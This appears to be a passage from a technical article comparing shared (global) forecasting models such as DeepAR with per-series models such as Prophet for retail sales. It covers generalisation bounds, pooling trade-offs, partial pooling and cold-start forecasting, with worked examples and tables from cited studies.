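| Test | Sales data | Series | Horizon | Tuning | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
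| Žunić and colleagues | One brand, monthly | At most 200 | 1 month | Prophet only | Prophet, on long histories |
| Towards Data Science | Food products, daily | 1,000 | 7 days | Mostly Prophet | Prophet |
| Miguel | Shop departments, daily | 70 | 28 days | Prophet only | Prophet |
| Jung and colleagues | Online shops, daily | 6,032 | 7 days | Both | DeepAR |

Prophet beat DeepAR whenever it had more tuning, and lost when both had the same number of tuning trials. The test that DeepAR won also had by far the most series, so the table can't separate the effect of tuning from that of having more data to pool. The Bosnian study supports the narrow conclusion that a company with at most a few hundred monthly series and nobody to tune the networks may well get better one-month forecasts of its top sellers from a carefully set up Prophet than from DeepAR+ or CNN-QR. Whether tuning or data mattered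 more, the study doesn't show that per-series models are better for items with long histories.

Amazon has much broader evidence on how often each kind of model is most accurate, though it isn't limited to sales. *A Flexible Forecasting Stack* (Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 10,000 runs of the tool that automatically picks the most accurate model for a customer's dataset. The tool picked DeepAR or CNN-QR in about 60% of cases, and Prophet, ARIMA, exponential smoothing or the NPTS baseline in the other 40%. The paper doesn't break the results down by number of series or length of history.

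## Why can one shared model serve products that behave differently?

Early papers on global models, including those on DeepAR and MQ-CNN, presented them as a tool for related series. *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) points out that many of those papers didn't explain clearly what "related" means. Montero-Manso and Hyndman argue that the series don't have to be related. They show that one shared function can produce any set of forecasts that separate models can, and that with enough series it is less likely to overfit.

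### Different histories are different inputs

Suppose a company fits a separate model fᵢ to each of 50,000 products, then makes a table that lists each product's complete sales history Xᵢ beside its own model's forecast, fᵢ(Xᵢ). If no two histories are the same, the table defines a single function g, because it gives exactly one forecast for each history. So g(Xᵢ) = fᵢ(Xᵢ) for every product, however much the separate models differ.

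The function g still exists when two products have identical histories. The per-series software fits the same model to both and makes the same forecast, so the table's two rows for that input agree. Conversely, a per-series method can always use g for every product.

This doesn't hold for regression in general. Montero-Manso and Hyndman give the example of forecasting ice cream and umbrella sales from temperature alone. On a given day, the two products have the same input but need different forecasts, and a single function of temperature can't give both. Adding each product's past sales to the inputs solves this. The proof also assumes that the per-series method uses only the sales history. If an analyst gives Prophet different market ceilings for two products with identical sales histories, a shared model needs those ceilings as inputs too to match Prophet's forecasts.

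The proof doesn't help the company find g, because the company had to make all 50,000 separate forecasts before it could fill in the table. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) raises this objection and argues that in practice the results still depend on how related the series are, how much data there is and how complex the model is.

### Why a shared model needs a longer memory

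The proof also requires g to use the complete history. In practice, as Damato and colleagues note, global models receive only a window of past values. In the earlier DeepAR example, a network with only recent sales and the date had to give ice cream and soup the same forecast for June. A longer window can also tell them apart. Suppose the shop has these monthly sales at the end of May:

| | Last May | Last June | This April | This May | June forecast from own history |
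|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 200 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Soup | 200 | 120 | 200 | 200 | 120 |

If the shared function uses only the last two months, the single forecast that minimizes squared error is 260, which is off by 140 for each product. With a 12-month window, the input includes last June, so the function can return 400 for one product and 120 for the other.

A per-series model can use a short window because its parameters contain information from the whole history. In the first section, the line fitted to coffee alone took only this week's sales as input, but its slope of −0.2 came from all five weeks. A shared model has no parameters specific to coffee, so it has to get this information from the window, unless it also receives something like an item embedding.

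In *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point. If next week's sales depend on the last P weeks in ways that differ by product, a shared model generally needs more than P weeks of input to reach the lowest possible error.

Suppose each of a shop's products sells an average of 100 units a week. For half of them, 80% of any difference from the average carries over to the next week. Customers stock up on the other half, so a week that is 20 units above average leads to one that is 16 below. After a week with 120 sales, the right forecast is 116 for a product in the first group and 84 for one in the second.

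A shared model that receives only the latest week can't tell persistent products from stockpiled ones, so its best forecast is always 100. If the random variation has a standard deviation of 12 units, the root mean squared error is 20, compared with 12 if the model knew the product's type. Receiving the week before as well lets the model estimate the type. If sales were 115 and then 120, the product is 28 times as likely to be persistent as stockpiled. The best forecast is then 115, the average of 116 for a persistent product and 84 for a stockpiled one, weighted by those odds. If sales were 104 and then 120, the odds are only 2.4 to 1 and the forecast is 107. Each additional week of history makes the product's type clearer, even though only the latest week affects next week's sales.

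Butera and colleagues tested this on 1,000 artificial series, each of which depended on its own last two values in a different way. Separate recurrent networks came close to the lowest possible error with just those two values as input, while a shared network needed many more. When the shared network also received a block of 46 values from 50 periods earlier, its error fell almost to the minimum too. Those older values had no direct effect on the next one, so they must have helped the network identify which kind of series it was forecasting. Each series had 10,000 values, more than any retailer could have for a product, which gave the separate networks an advantage.

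### The generalisation bound

To explain why a shared model might forecast better, Montero-Manso and Hyndman use a standard result from learning theory. The more functions a method can choose from, the more likely it is that one of them fits past sales by luck. For separate models, the result is

E_out < E_in + √[(log|H₁| + … + log|H_K| + log(2/δ)) / 2NK]

and for a shared model it is

E_out < E_in + √[(log|J| + log(2/δ)) / 2NK]

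E_in is the average error on the training data and E_out is the expected error on new data, both on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the number of series. N is the effective sample size of each series, which is usually less than its length because neighbouring weeks resemble each other. |Hᵢ| is the number of functions the per-series method can choose from for product i, and |J| is the number the global method can choose from. Each inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

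The proof first uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the probability that a function chosen in advance has an average training error far below its expected error. If the method picks the best of many functions, that probability grows at most in proportion to their number. With three candidate functions per product, separate models have nine possible combinations for two products and 3ᴷ for K products. A shared model chooses from the same three functions, however many products there are.

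To count the functions, Montero-Manso and Hyndman note that a computer stores each parameter as a 64-bit number with about 2⁶⁴ possible values. Each parameter therefore adds 64 × log 2, or about 44.4, to the top of the fraction. Suppose that each separate model has five parameters and the shared network has 23,000, like DeepAR's default network. With N = 100 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term gives these limits on the gap between training error and error on new data:

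| | 200 products | 50,000 products |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, separate models | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Parameters, shared network | 23,000 | 23,000 |
| Largest gap, separate models | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Largest gap, shared network | 5.05 | 0.32 |

The limit for separate models stays the same because each new product adds parameters as well as data. The shared network gets more data with no extra parameters, so its limit falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of products. The two limits are equal at 4,600 products, which is the shared network's 23,000 parameters divided by the 5 in each separate model. With 50,000 products, giving each product its own ten-number embedding would remove the network's advantage, because it would then have 523,000 parameters, compared with 250,000 across the separate models.

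### What the bound leaves open

The bound limits only the gap between the two errors, so the error itself can still be large. A model that forecasts zero for every product has almost no gap, because it has no alternatives to choose between, but its forecasts are useless. Upper limits also can't rank two methods. If one method's error is below 0.5 and another's is below 0.9, the second may still be more accurate. Montero-Manso and Hyndman accept that their bounds are loose and call the comparison a heuristic. Only the 0.32 in the table is informative, because an error on this scale can never exceed 1.

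The bound also applies to the average over all products. The paper shows that, for any single product, the per-series method has the better bound if both methods choose from the same functions, because it can pick the function that fits that product best. A company could therefore improve its average accuracy with a shared model and still get worse forecasts for its best seller.

The assumption that the series are independent is doubtful in retail, where a heatwave changes the sales of hundreds of products in the same week. Kuznetsov and Mariet (2018), in *Foundations of Sequence-to-Sequence Modeling for Time Series*, had already derived bounds that allow for correlated series and for patterns that change over time. Without the terms for changing patterns, the bound on the gap is proportional to √(kT/m) for a shared neural network and √(log m / T) for separate linear models, where m is the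 number of series, T is their length, and k is the number of groups needed for the series within each group to be nearly independent. These bounds favour a shared model for many short series and separate models for a few long ones. Strong correlation between products makes k larger and weakens the case for sharing.

The shared model in that comparison learns from only one forecast date per series, whereas DeepAR and MQ-CNN learn from many. Kuznetsov and Mariet call the second kind "hybrid" models and find that they can have good guarantees with either many short series or a few long ones. These guarantees weaken if the relationship between past and future sales changes over time.

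### Pooled linear models

Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested their argument with a very simple global model, a pooled linear autoregression. It is a weighted sum of past sales with the same weights for every series, like the shared line for coffee, tea and cocoa, but it uses many past values instead of one. They put all the series on a similar scale, gave the model no information about seasons, and tried every possible number of past values, or lags.

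On 617 monthly series from the M1 competition, a model with 25 lags beat all the per-series methods. It had 25 parameters, while the automatic ARIMA models had about 1,600 between them. The error fell by almost 30% between 12 and 13 lags. A simple formula shows why the thirteenth can matter so much:

next month = this month + (same month last year − the month before that)

For June, this gives 200 + (400 − 200) = 400 for the ice cream and 200 + (120 − 200) = 120 for the soup. Light bulbs that sell 200 a month all year get 200 + (200 − 200) = 200. One linear formula gives sensible forecasts for all three products, but it needs last May's sales, from 13 months before the forecast month. Fitting the formula by least squares may give different weights.

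A per-series model can't estimate that many weights. To fit 40 lags, it would need at least 80 months of sales. Montero-Manso and Hyndman think 10 to 100 observations per parameter would be more realistic, which means 400 to 4,000 months.

With enough lags, the pooled linear model beat the per-series methods on nearly all of the paper's datasets, which include electricity use, hospital products, web visits and tourism. The two exceptions were a set of US macroeconomic indicators and a competition dataset in which two-thirds of the series were artificial, and even there it beat two of the three per-series methods. The charts show the test error for every number of lags, so the best result is probably a little better than a company would get by choosing the number beforehand. For several datasets, the researchers also left out series too short for the number of lags. When they kept all 1,428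 monthly series from the M3 competition, the shortest one limited the number of lags, and the linear model did clearly worse than the per-series methods. A neural network with the same inputs came close to those methods.

The two sales datasets, monthly sales of car parts and a retailer's weekly profit on each product, both contain many zeros. With very few lags, the pooled model beat the per-series methods by a wide margin on these datasets, but adding lags made it less accurate. Montero-Manso and Hyndman have no good explanation for this. A shop with many slow-selling products therefore can't assume that more lags will help.

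These results show that pooling can work without a neural network, which partly answers a question that DeepAR's original tests left open. But the pooled model also differed from its competitors in other ways, such as its number of lags. Only one experiment compared pooled and separate linear models with the same lags. The pooled model was more accurate in most settings, but all the series were very closely related because they came from repeated measurements of the same swinging double pendulum.

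### Overfitting or complex patterns?

Montero-Manso and Hyndman found that per-series models had lower training errors than global ones on the M1, M3, M4 and tourism data, but their errors rose more on new data. Overfitting explains this better than a lack of flexibility does. Developers of global networks had often credited their success to capturing complex patterns that simple per-series models miss, but in that case the per-series models should have fit past data poorly.

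*The Simulacrum* (2026) also concludes that accuracy is often limited by how well a method estimates its parameters, not by how complex a pattern it can represent. It cites a study in which ARIMA with careful data preparation matched or beat pretrained forecasting models on a public collection of datasets. Pooling is therefore one way to improve poor estimates, but a better procedure for fitting each series separately may be another.

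The hardest test of a shared model in Montero-Manso and Hyndman's paper used all 100,000 series from M4 at once, from hourly to yearly data. Every global model received only the last 12 values. The scores are MASE for forecasts one period ahead:

| Model | MASE |
|---|---|
| ARIMA, per series | 0.762 |
| Exponential smoothing, per series | 0.764 |
| Pooled linear model | 0.928 |
| Shared neural network | 0.815 |
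| Shared neural network with added features | 0.760 |

The added features were the frequency of the data and summary statistics calculated from each series. They gave the network information that 12 values could not provide, and its performance went from clearly worse than ARIMA's to very slightly better. This is consistent with the equivalence result, since a shared model can serve very different series if its inputs distinguish them.

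### Limits of a shared linear formula

A pooled linear model can perform poorly even with a long window. Butera and colleagues generated artificial series, each following its own linear rule with two lags. Separate linear models with two lags came close to the lowest possible error with only 300 training values each, while a pooled linear model remained clearly worse even with 300 lags. In the example with persistent and stockpiled products, the best forecast gives more or less weight to this week's sales depending on what happened the week before. A neural network can vary this weight, but in a linear formula it is fixed.

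Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, compare the actual forecast errors of pooled and separate linear regressions, instead of upper limits on them. When there are many series, each with T observations, the difference in mean squared error (pooled minus separate) depends on

Δ − h/T

where Δ is the cost of ignoring differences between the series and h/T is the cost of estimating each model from limited data. Suppose Δ is 10 and h is 300. With 12 months of sales, the result is 10 − 25 = −15, so pooling is better. With 60 months, it is 10 − 5 = 5, and separate models are better. The two are level at 30 months.

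Adding more products doesn't eliminate Δ. But Pesaran and colleagues give both regressions the same inputs, whereas Montero-Manso and Hyndman's pooled models could use many more lags than a separate model could. Extra lags can reduce Δ by letting forecasts differ more between products.

Pesaran and colleagues found that pooling reduced the average squared error of house price forecasts for 362 US metropolitan areas by 8% compared with separate regressions. Separate regressions were the least accurate method tested for 44% of 187 consumer price categories. The pooled regression was the most accurate for 20% of the categories and the least accurate for 40%.

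## When does learning across products make forecasts worse?

Learning across products makes a product's forecast worse when the product behaves differently from the others, the model's inputs don't show the difference, and the product's own history is long enough to reveal it. A common difference is how products respond to discounts, since some sell far more when discounted and others barely react.

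### An average price effect

Suppose a shop sells soft drinks and baby formula, and each product normally sells 100 units a week. A 1% price cut raises sales of a soft drink by 2% and sales of formula by 0.5%, so the price effects are −2 and −0.5. The shop fits one linear regression to all the products, with a single price coefficient and no input for the type of product. If both groups have the same number of products and equally variable prices, the coefficient will be the average, −1.25. With 10% off everything, the forecasts are:

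| | Actual sales | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft drink | 120 | 112.5 | 7.5 too low |
| Baby formula | 105 | 112.5 | 7.5 too high |
| Both | 225 | 225 | 0 |

The total is exactly right, so a manager who checks only totals would see no problem. Adding more products of the same two kinds wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate of −1.25 more precise.

The coefficient is a simple average only if prices vary equally. Least squares gives more weight to products whose prices change a lot, so products with few promotions get the worst promotion forecasts. If the shop discounts soft drinks so often that the variance of their prices is four times that of formula prices, the coefficient becomes −(4 × 2 + 0.5) ÷ 5 = −1.7. The forecast for formula is then 117, which is 12 too high, while the forecast for soft drinks is only 3 too low.

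Opposite seasonal patterns can cancel out. If sun cream sells 50% above its average in July and cold remedies sell 50% below theirs, the average July effect across the two products is zero.

An average price coefficient can still be more accurate than a separate estimate for each product. Suppose sales vary by about 30% from week to week for reasons other than price, and the price varies by about 10%. After n weeks, an estimate of one product's coefficient from its own sales has a typical error of about 0.3 ÷ (0.1 × √n), or 3/√n. The shared coefficient is off by 0.75 however many weeks of data there are. The two errors are equal at 16 weeks, so the shared model is better only when a product has less than 16 weeks of sales.

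A flexible shared model with a long input window could avoid the problem, because the window may show how each product responded to earlier promotions. That doesn't work for a product with no promotion in the window.

### Small catalogues, big sellers and unusual products

A network can also be too large for the catalogue. A bakery with 20 products and two years of weekly sales has 2,080 sales figures, while DeepAR has roughly 23,000 weights, or about 11 per figure. The bakery could still share data across products with a smaller model, such as a pooled linear model with 12 lags, which has only 13 parameters.

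Careful tuning can partly make up for a small dataset. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* includes a test on 72 monthly series, two-thirds of them artificial. The average percentage error was 13.6% for DeepAR with default settings, 12.2% for exponential smoothing and 11.5% for a tuned recurrent network trained on all 72 series.

Big sellers dominate training when the model is fitted to minimise the total squared error in units sold. Suppose the forecast for milk, which sells 2,000 cartons a week, is typically off by 10%, while the forecast for saffron is off by both of the two jars it sells. Reducing milk's error to 9% lowers the total squared error by 200² − 180² = 7,600, as much as perfect forecasts for 1,900 products like saffron would. Training will therefore make forecasts worse for hundreds of slow sellers if doing so slightly improves the forecast for milk.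 DeepAR's scaling reduces this problem, but it still picks training windows from big sellers more often.

The choice of error measure can hide such a trade-off. Triebe and colleagues compared two shared models on the electricity load of 37 US utilities. Their model's mean absolute error was 28% lower than that of XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. But its mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which gives every utility equal weight, was only slightly lower, at 0.58 against 0.59 for XGBoost.

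An unusual product has little influence on a shared model. Suppose a supermarket sells 5,000 products, including school blazers, and 80% of each year's blazer sales come in August. A separate model can estimate the August peak from ten years of blazer sales. Blazers are only a small part of the shared model's training data, so training will adjust the weights to fit them only if doing so barely worsens the forecasts for other products. Giving the shared model last August's sales as an input would solve this problem, but an unusual response to prices or weather is harder to capture.

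*Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (Ahmadi, Zareipour and Leung, 2025) describes two areas of Alberta, Canada, where electricity use falls by up to 30% in the hours before a price spike and then recovers. One price coefficient for the whole province would understate that response if other areas react less.

### The simulation study

*Global Models for Time Series Forecasting* is the broadest controlled test of these effects. The researchers generated artificial series from five known rules, so they could control how much the series had in common. Two rules are linear, with each value depending on the previous three values in one and on the value 12 months earlier in the other. The other three are nonlinear: a chaotic model of population growth, a rule that switches between linear formulas when the series crosses a threshold, and the Mackey-Glass equation, which describes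 white blood cell counts. The researchers used up to 100 series per dataset and averaged the errors over 100 or 1,000 datasets for each setting. The scores below are symmetric MAPE, which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value.

When all the series followed the same rule, with each value depending on the previous three, pooling helped if the series were short. With 100 series of 18 values each, the error was 17.7% for a pooled linear model and 19.5% for separate models with the same three lags. With only a few series, however, separate models with two lags were the most accurate. With 100 series of 180 values each, the pooled and separate models had almost the same error (21.1% against 21.2%).

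The team then gave each of the 100 series its own coefficients:

| Rule behind the series | Separate linear models | Pooled linear model | Shared recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last three values | 19.95 | 21.72 | 20.88 |
| Same month last year | 21.65 | 22.02 | 22.15 |
| Chaotic population model | 27.56 | 27.63 | 27.54 |
| Threshold rule | 27.16 | 26.67 | 25.93 |
| Mackey-Glass equation | 10.87 | 11.95 | 6.76 |

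The pooled linear model did worse than separate linear models on four of the five rules, though only barely on the chaotic one. For the seasonal rule, the researchers drew each series' coefficient at random between −0.5 and 0.5, so a strong month last year pointed to a strong month this year in some series and a weak one in others. The average effect was close to zero. The pooled model's error was 22.02%, only slightly lower than the 22.11% of separate models that used just the last three months and so had no seasonal input.

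In the first row, increasing the number of lags from three to ten reduced the network's error from 21.78% to 20.88%, although each value depended only on the previous three. The pooled linear model's error stayed at 21.72%. This fits the earlier argument that older values help a nonlinear model work out what kind of series it is forecasting. The network was still less accurate than separate models of the right form.

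The researchers didn't train a separate network for each Mackey-Glass series, so the network's large lead there doesn't prove that pooling helped. For the threshold rule, they did test separate models of exactly the right form, but these had the highest error of all, 29.10%, because 240 values per series were too few to estimate them well. Even when the right kind of model for a product is known, the product's own history may be too short to fit it.

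### Two experiments on power grids

Ahmadi and colleagues tested pooling on Alberta's hourly electricity load with three kinds of model. One was ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, and the others were the tree-based XGBoost and LightGBM. These are the average errors as a percentage of each area's maximum load:

| | One model per area | One shared model | One model per group of areas |
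|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 2.14 | 2.19 | 2.15 |
| XGBoost | 2.35 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| LightGBM | 2.35 | 2.28 | 2.27 |

Pooling made the linear model slightly worse and the tree models slightly better. Ahmadi and colleagues explain that decision trees can't forecast values outside the range of their training data, so they benefit from the additional conditions in other areas' data. A linear model can already extrapolate, and pooling dilutes what it has learned about each area. The differences are small, and some reverse under a different error measure. On ordinary MAPE, pooling improved ridge regression from 7.0% to 6.9% and worsened XGBoost from 12.9% to 13.1%.

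Triebe and colleagues compared a version of their model that shared data across all grid nodes with one that split the nodes into three groups with similar features, such as trend and seasonal strength. Grouping reduced the mean absolute error for the total load by 6.5%. At individual nodes, however, average MASE rose from 0.86 to 0.87, and a similar score based on squared errors rose from 0.67 to 0.74.

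The team's explanation is that each group's model had fewer series to learn from and overfitted more, but the three models' errors differed and partly cancelled out in the total. A retailer could see the same effect and get better forecasts for a warehouse but worse ones for single products. The test doesn't show whether pooling beats separate models, because the team didn't fit a full model to each node. Even the version with one shared model estimated trend and seasonality separately for each node and shared only the effects of recent load and temperature.

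### Telling the model what it is forecasting

The smallest change to a shared model is to add an input that identifies the product or its group. In the soft drink example, adding a group label to a linear regression would only shift one group's forecasts by a constant. To recover both price effects, −2 and −0.5, the regression would also need the label multiplied by the price as an input. Neural networks and decision trees can learn such combinations without that extra input.

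The simulation study tested labels on a mixture of four chaotic patterns. The labels reduced the recurrent network's error by 4.2%, from 38.27% to 36.68%. They reduced a simpler network's error by 1.9% and LightGBM's by 0.9%, but didn't improve the pooled linear model. These gains were modest even though the labels were always correct. A retailer's categories may not match the differences that matter, as Crisp suspected when it put all dairy products in one category.

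Labels can also identify individual products. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) describes the winning entry in VN2, a retail forecasting and ordering contest. The entry used a single shared model with the identity of each product, store and series as inputs, although its win doesn't show how much those inputs contributed.

### Separate models for groups of products

A company can also sort its products into groups and train one model for each. The result then depends on how it forms the groups. *Ensembles of Localised Models* tested a safer version that repeats the grouping with two to seven groups and averages the six resulting forecasts for each series. The table shows symmetric MAPE on five of its eight datasets, none of which contains retail sales:

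| | M3 | M4, monthly | Hospital products | Tourism | Web traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared network | 14.82 | 14.21 | 19.80 | 15.99 | 46.52 |
| Five copies with different starting weights, averaged | 14.74 | 14.39 | 19.76 | 16.21 | 46.42 |
| Random groups, averaged | 14.64 | 14.04 | 19.41 | 16.49 | 47.03 |
| Groups of similar series, averaged | 14.14 | 13.48 | 19.40 | 16.46 | 46.99 |
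| Exponential smoothing, per series | 14.14 | 13.53 | 17.46 | 15.07 | 52.54 |
| Shared network averaged with exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 13.54 | 12.73 | 17.36 | 14.26 | 48.07 |

Grouping similar series reduced the error by about 5% on the M3 and M4 data. Random groups gave about a quarter of that reduction, so part of it came from having more models to average. For hospital products, random groups did as well as groups of similar series. Grouping made forecasts worse for tourism and web traffic, where most series already resemble each other and splitting them mainly leaves each model with less data.

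Relying on a single grouping is riskier than averaging over several. On M4, one grouping raised the pooled linear model's error from 13.8% to 23.1%, while averaging over several groupings with the same method reduced it to 13.0%.

The last row of the table is the most useful for a company that already runs both shared and per-series models. Averaging one shared network with two per-series methods, without any grouping, gave the lowest error on four of the five datasets. It failed on web traffic, where the per-series forecasts were poor.

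Products with similar sales curves don't necessarily respond to price in the same way. *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models* therefore groups series by forecast error. It divides the series into groups at random, fits a model to each group, and moves each series to the model that forecasts it best, then repeats the last two steps. In the soft drink example, the two initial models might have price effects of −1.4 and −1.1. Most soft drinks would move to the −1.4 model and most formula to the other, which would push the two estimates further apart with each round.

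This works less well when the groups aren't clearly distinct. According to the paper, separate models also do about as well when the patterns are simple and the series moderately long. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) allows groups of just one series but adds a penalty for every extra model. An unusual car would get its own model only if the improvement in accuracy outweighed that penalty.

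### Partial pooling

Hierarchical Bayesian models give all products a common prior and combine it with each product's own data, so the balance between shared and separate estimates depends on how much data the product has. In the soft drink example, the prior has a mean of −1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.75. Under the earlier assumptions about prices and sales, the product's own estimate gets a weight of n/(n + 16) after n weeks. If a soft drink's first four weeks suggest a price effect of −4, that estimate gets a weight of 0.2, and the combined estimate is 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × (−1.25) = −1.8, close to the true −2. After 48 weeks, the weight on the product's own estimate rises to 0.75, and the prior's weight falls to 0.25.

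Bai and Chu (2025), in *When Does Pooling Pay?*, applied the same idea to more than 19,000 series of intermittent demand. For each item, their model estimates the chance of any sale in a period and the usual size of a sale. They measured the effect of partial pooling by running the model with and without the shared prior. With only six months of history, the prior reduced quantile loss by 11.8% for Royal Air Force spare parts, 5.2% for vehicles and 2.3% for car parts. With the full history, it reduced the loss by about 1% for the first two but made forecasts for car parts 2.2% worse.

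Dividing the items into finer groups, each with its own prior, improved the loss by only 0.6% in a validation test on M5, the Walmart data. Giving less weight to old sales improved it by about 9%. For a retailer with similar data, choosing how quickly to reduce the weight on older sales may matter far more than choosing how to group the products.

The weight on an item's own history also predicted how the model would compare with DeepAR:

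| Data | Median weight on own history | Partial pooling compared with DeepAR |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Air Force spare parts | 0.11 | 7.8% better |
| Vehicles | 0.42 | 2.8% better |
| Car parts | 0.63 | No clear difference |
| Online shop | 0.90 | 4.1% worse |
| Walmart | 0.93 | At least 9.1% worse |

The weight is available before training, so a company could use it to decide whether a network is worth training. But this rule rests on only five datasets, and the last two are also the only daily ones. DeepAR can use the calendar when forecasting daily sales, but Bai and Chu's model can't. DeepAR also ran without tuning or retraining, while Bai and Chu's model received each new batch of sales. The win on spare parts has little practical value because forecasting zero for every quantile scored just as well.

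### Fine-tuning for each product

Fine-tuning starts with a trained shared model and continues training it on one product's sales. In the soft drink example, this would move a soft drink's price effect from −1.25 towards the value that best fits its own history. Stopping early has much the same effect as partial pooling, because the estimate stays close to the shared one.

The evidence that Ahmadi and colleagues review comes mainly from electricity forecasting. Some researchers fine-tune only the last layers of a network, so that fewer weights have to be estimated from each series. One study found that fine-tuned forecasts were usually better than the shared model's but sometimes worse. The main risk is that a series' own data may be poor or unrepresentative. If a product had two one-week promotions in two years, for example, fine-tuning could fit the model to whatever else happened in those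 two weeks. A chain that fine-tunes a model for each of 100,000 products also has to store and retrain them all.

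## How much sales history does each method need?

Suppose a shop starts selling a new ice cream in January and records its sales every month. The table shows what each method can estimate as the history grows, if Prophet runs with default settings and the shop has plenty of older products to train the networks on.

| Months of sales | Prophet | DeepAR or CNN-QR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No forecast | A typical launch for a product of this category and price |
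| 6 | Level and trend | The ice cream's own level, with a seasonal pattern learned from other products |
| 18 | Level and a trend with up to 13 bends | The same, plus its own sales from last summer if the context is long enough |
| 60 | Level, trend and a yearly pattern from five full years | Little more than at 18 months |

The networks gain little from additional years of history because they forecast from a window of recent sales. Older sales affect the forecast only through training, where the ice cream is one product among thousands. Prophet uses all five years directly. This fits the Bosnian study, where only Prophet did much worse on short histories.

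### Prophet's two-year threshold

Prophet needs at least two sales figures to run. By default, it includes a yearly pattern once there are two years of history, according to *set_auto_seasonalities* (2026), a page of its documentation. Facebook's *R/prophet.R*, the source code, measures this as 730 days between the first and last dates. Twenty-four monthly figures dated to the first of the month span only about 700 days, so a monthly series needs 25 to get the yearly pattern.

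Short histories also get fewer potential changepoints than the usual 25: three for six months of data and 13 for 18 months.

Suppose the ice cream sells 40, 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 tubs from January to June. Without a yearly pattern, Prophet can only fit the rise as growth, so it extends the line and forecasts 260 tubs for December, when the shop will probably sell very few.

A user can turn on the yearly pattern with one setting, but Prophet then has to estimate 20 more coefficients from the same six sales figures. Facebook demonstrates the problem with a daily temperature cycle. When Prophet had temperatures only from midnight to 6 a.m., its forecasts for the rest of the day swung far more than the temperatures in the history, because no data constrained that part of the cycle. Facebook advises forecasting only the hours that the data cover. For the ice cream, that would mean no forecasts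 until January.

After a full year, every calendar month has at least one figure, and switching the pattern on early can make sense. Suppose monthly sales vary randomly with a standard deviation of 20 tubs and, to keep things simple, the trend is known. If the model has seen a month once, the random variation in last year's figure adds to this year's, so the typical error is √(20² + 20²) = 28. Leaving the pattern out replaces the first of those terms with the size of the seasonal effect:

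| Typical seasonal effect | Error without the pattern | With it, month seen once | With it, month seen twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tubs | 22 | 28 | 24 |
| 50 tubs | 54 | 28 | 24 |

The model for a strongly seasonal product should therefore include a yearly pattern after 12 months of sales. For a weakly seasonal product, it would take more than four years of sales before the pattern improved the forecast, although Prophet includes it after two. The user can also narrow the prior on the seasonal coefficients, which weakens the pattern without removing it.

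### How a network forecasts a launch

Forecasting a product with little or no sales history is called a cold start. *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) describes two features that prepare the network for it. An age input counts the periods since the product's first recorded sales, and zero padding lets a training window start before the product existed by filling the empty periods with zeros.

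With eight weeks of context and a four-week horizon, for example, a window can start eight weeks before a launch. The context is then eight zeros, and the network has to forecast the first four weeks of sales. A shop with records of 5,000 launches can give the network 5,000 such examples. The network needs the age input because eight zeros could also come from an older product, such as saffron, that nobody has bought for eight weeks.

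DeepAR's scale factor is 1 for any product with no sales yet, so the network has to infer the level of sales from the category, price and other covariates. Launches are also underrepresented in training, because the published rule picks training windows in proportion to their scale factor. A product that sells 100 units a week has a scale factor of 101 in an ordinary window and 1 in a window that ends at its launch, so training would pick the ordinary window 101 times as often. A company that launches many products may want to change that rule.

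The Amazon data in DeepAR's original tests included products introduced only weeks before the forecast date. Salinas and colleagues say that DeepAR can forecast items with little or no history, but they give no separate score for the new products.

### Why a new product needs similar older ones

AWS's *Build a cold start time series forecasting engine using AutoGluon*, a tutorial now marked obsolete, states the key assumption that items with similar characteristics should have similar sales paths. It trains DeepAR on 370 artificial series and forecasts four new ones, but does not report how accurate the forecasts were.

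If the shop has never sold frozen desserts, the network has no launches of similar products to learn from. Even when it has some, the more their sales differed, the less precise the forecast will be. If five earlier ice creams sold 30, 50, 60, 90 and 400 tubs in their first month, the shop can expect the sixth to sell about 60, but it can't rule out 400. Metadata narrows the range only if it includes whatever made the 400-tub ice cream popular.

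In Amazon Forecast, DeepAR+ and CNN-QR originally inferred from the metadata which products were related. AWS's *Generate cold start forecasts for products with no historical data* announces a different method, which first selects the existing products with the most similar metadata and then learns from those. For a new T-shirt, it would use earlier T-shirts and ignore shoes.

AWS claims that the new forecasts are "up to 45% more accurate" than Amazon's own earlier cold-start forecasts. The announcement doesn't give the average gain, the dataset or the error measure. It also doesn't include a comparison with a simple rule, such as averaging the first months' sales of the last five T-shirts, so a retailer can't tell from this figure whether the service is worth using for new products.

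### A cold-start study from 2026

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models*, provide better evidence. Their model, CDLF, is a generative network that turns random noise into possible sales paths. It uses fixed facts about the new product, the sales histories of similar older ones and any early sales of the product itself. The main test used weekly sales of 86 Intel processors, with facts such as the number of cores, clock speed and average selling price. These are the mean absolute errors, in thousands:

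| Method | 1–8 weeks ahead | 9–16 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| CDLF | 14.5 | 20.0 |
| TiGo-ETS, an ensemble based on similar products | 17.2 | 23.6 |
| Quantile regression forest | 21.0 | 27.0 |
| Bayesian nonparametric model | 26.8 | 33.8 |
| Bass model | 30.8 | 35.1 |

The Bass model did worst. It is a classic formula for how a new product spreads, first to people who try it independently and then to people who imitate them. The two best methods both use the histories of similar products. CDLF's error was about 15% lower than TiGo-ETS's at both horizons.

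These scores average over forecasts from successive dates in each processor's life, so they don't show how accurate the methods were before launch. Processors are also a favourable case, because a new generation usually has an obvious predecessor. A shop would have to estimate the average selling price of a product it hasn't sold yet.

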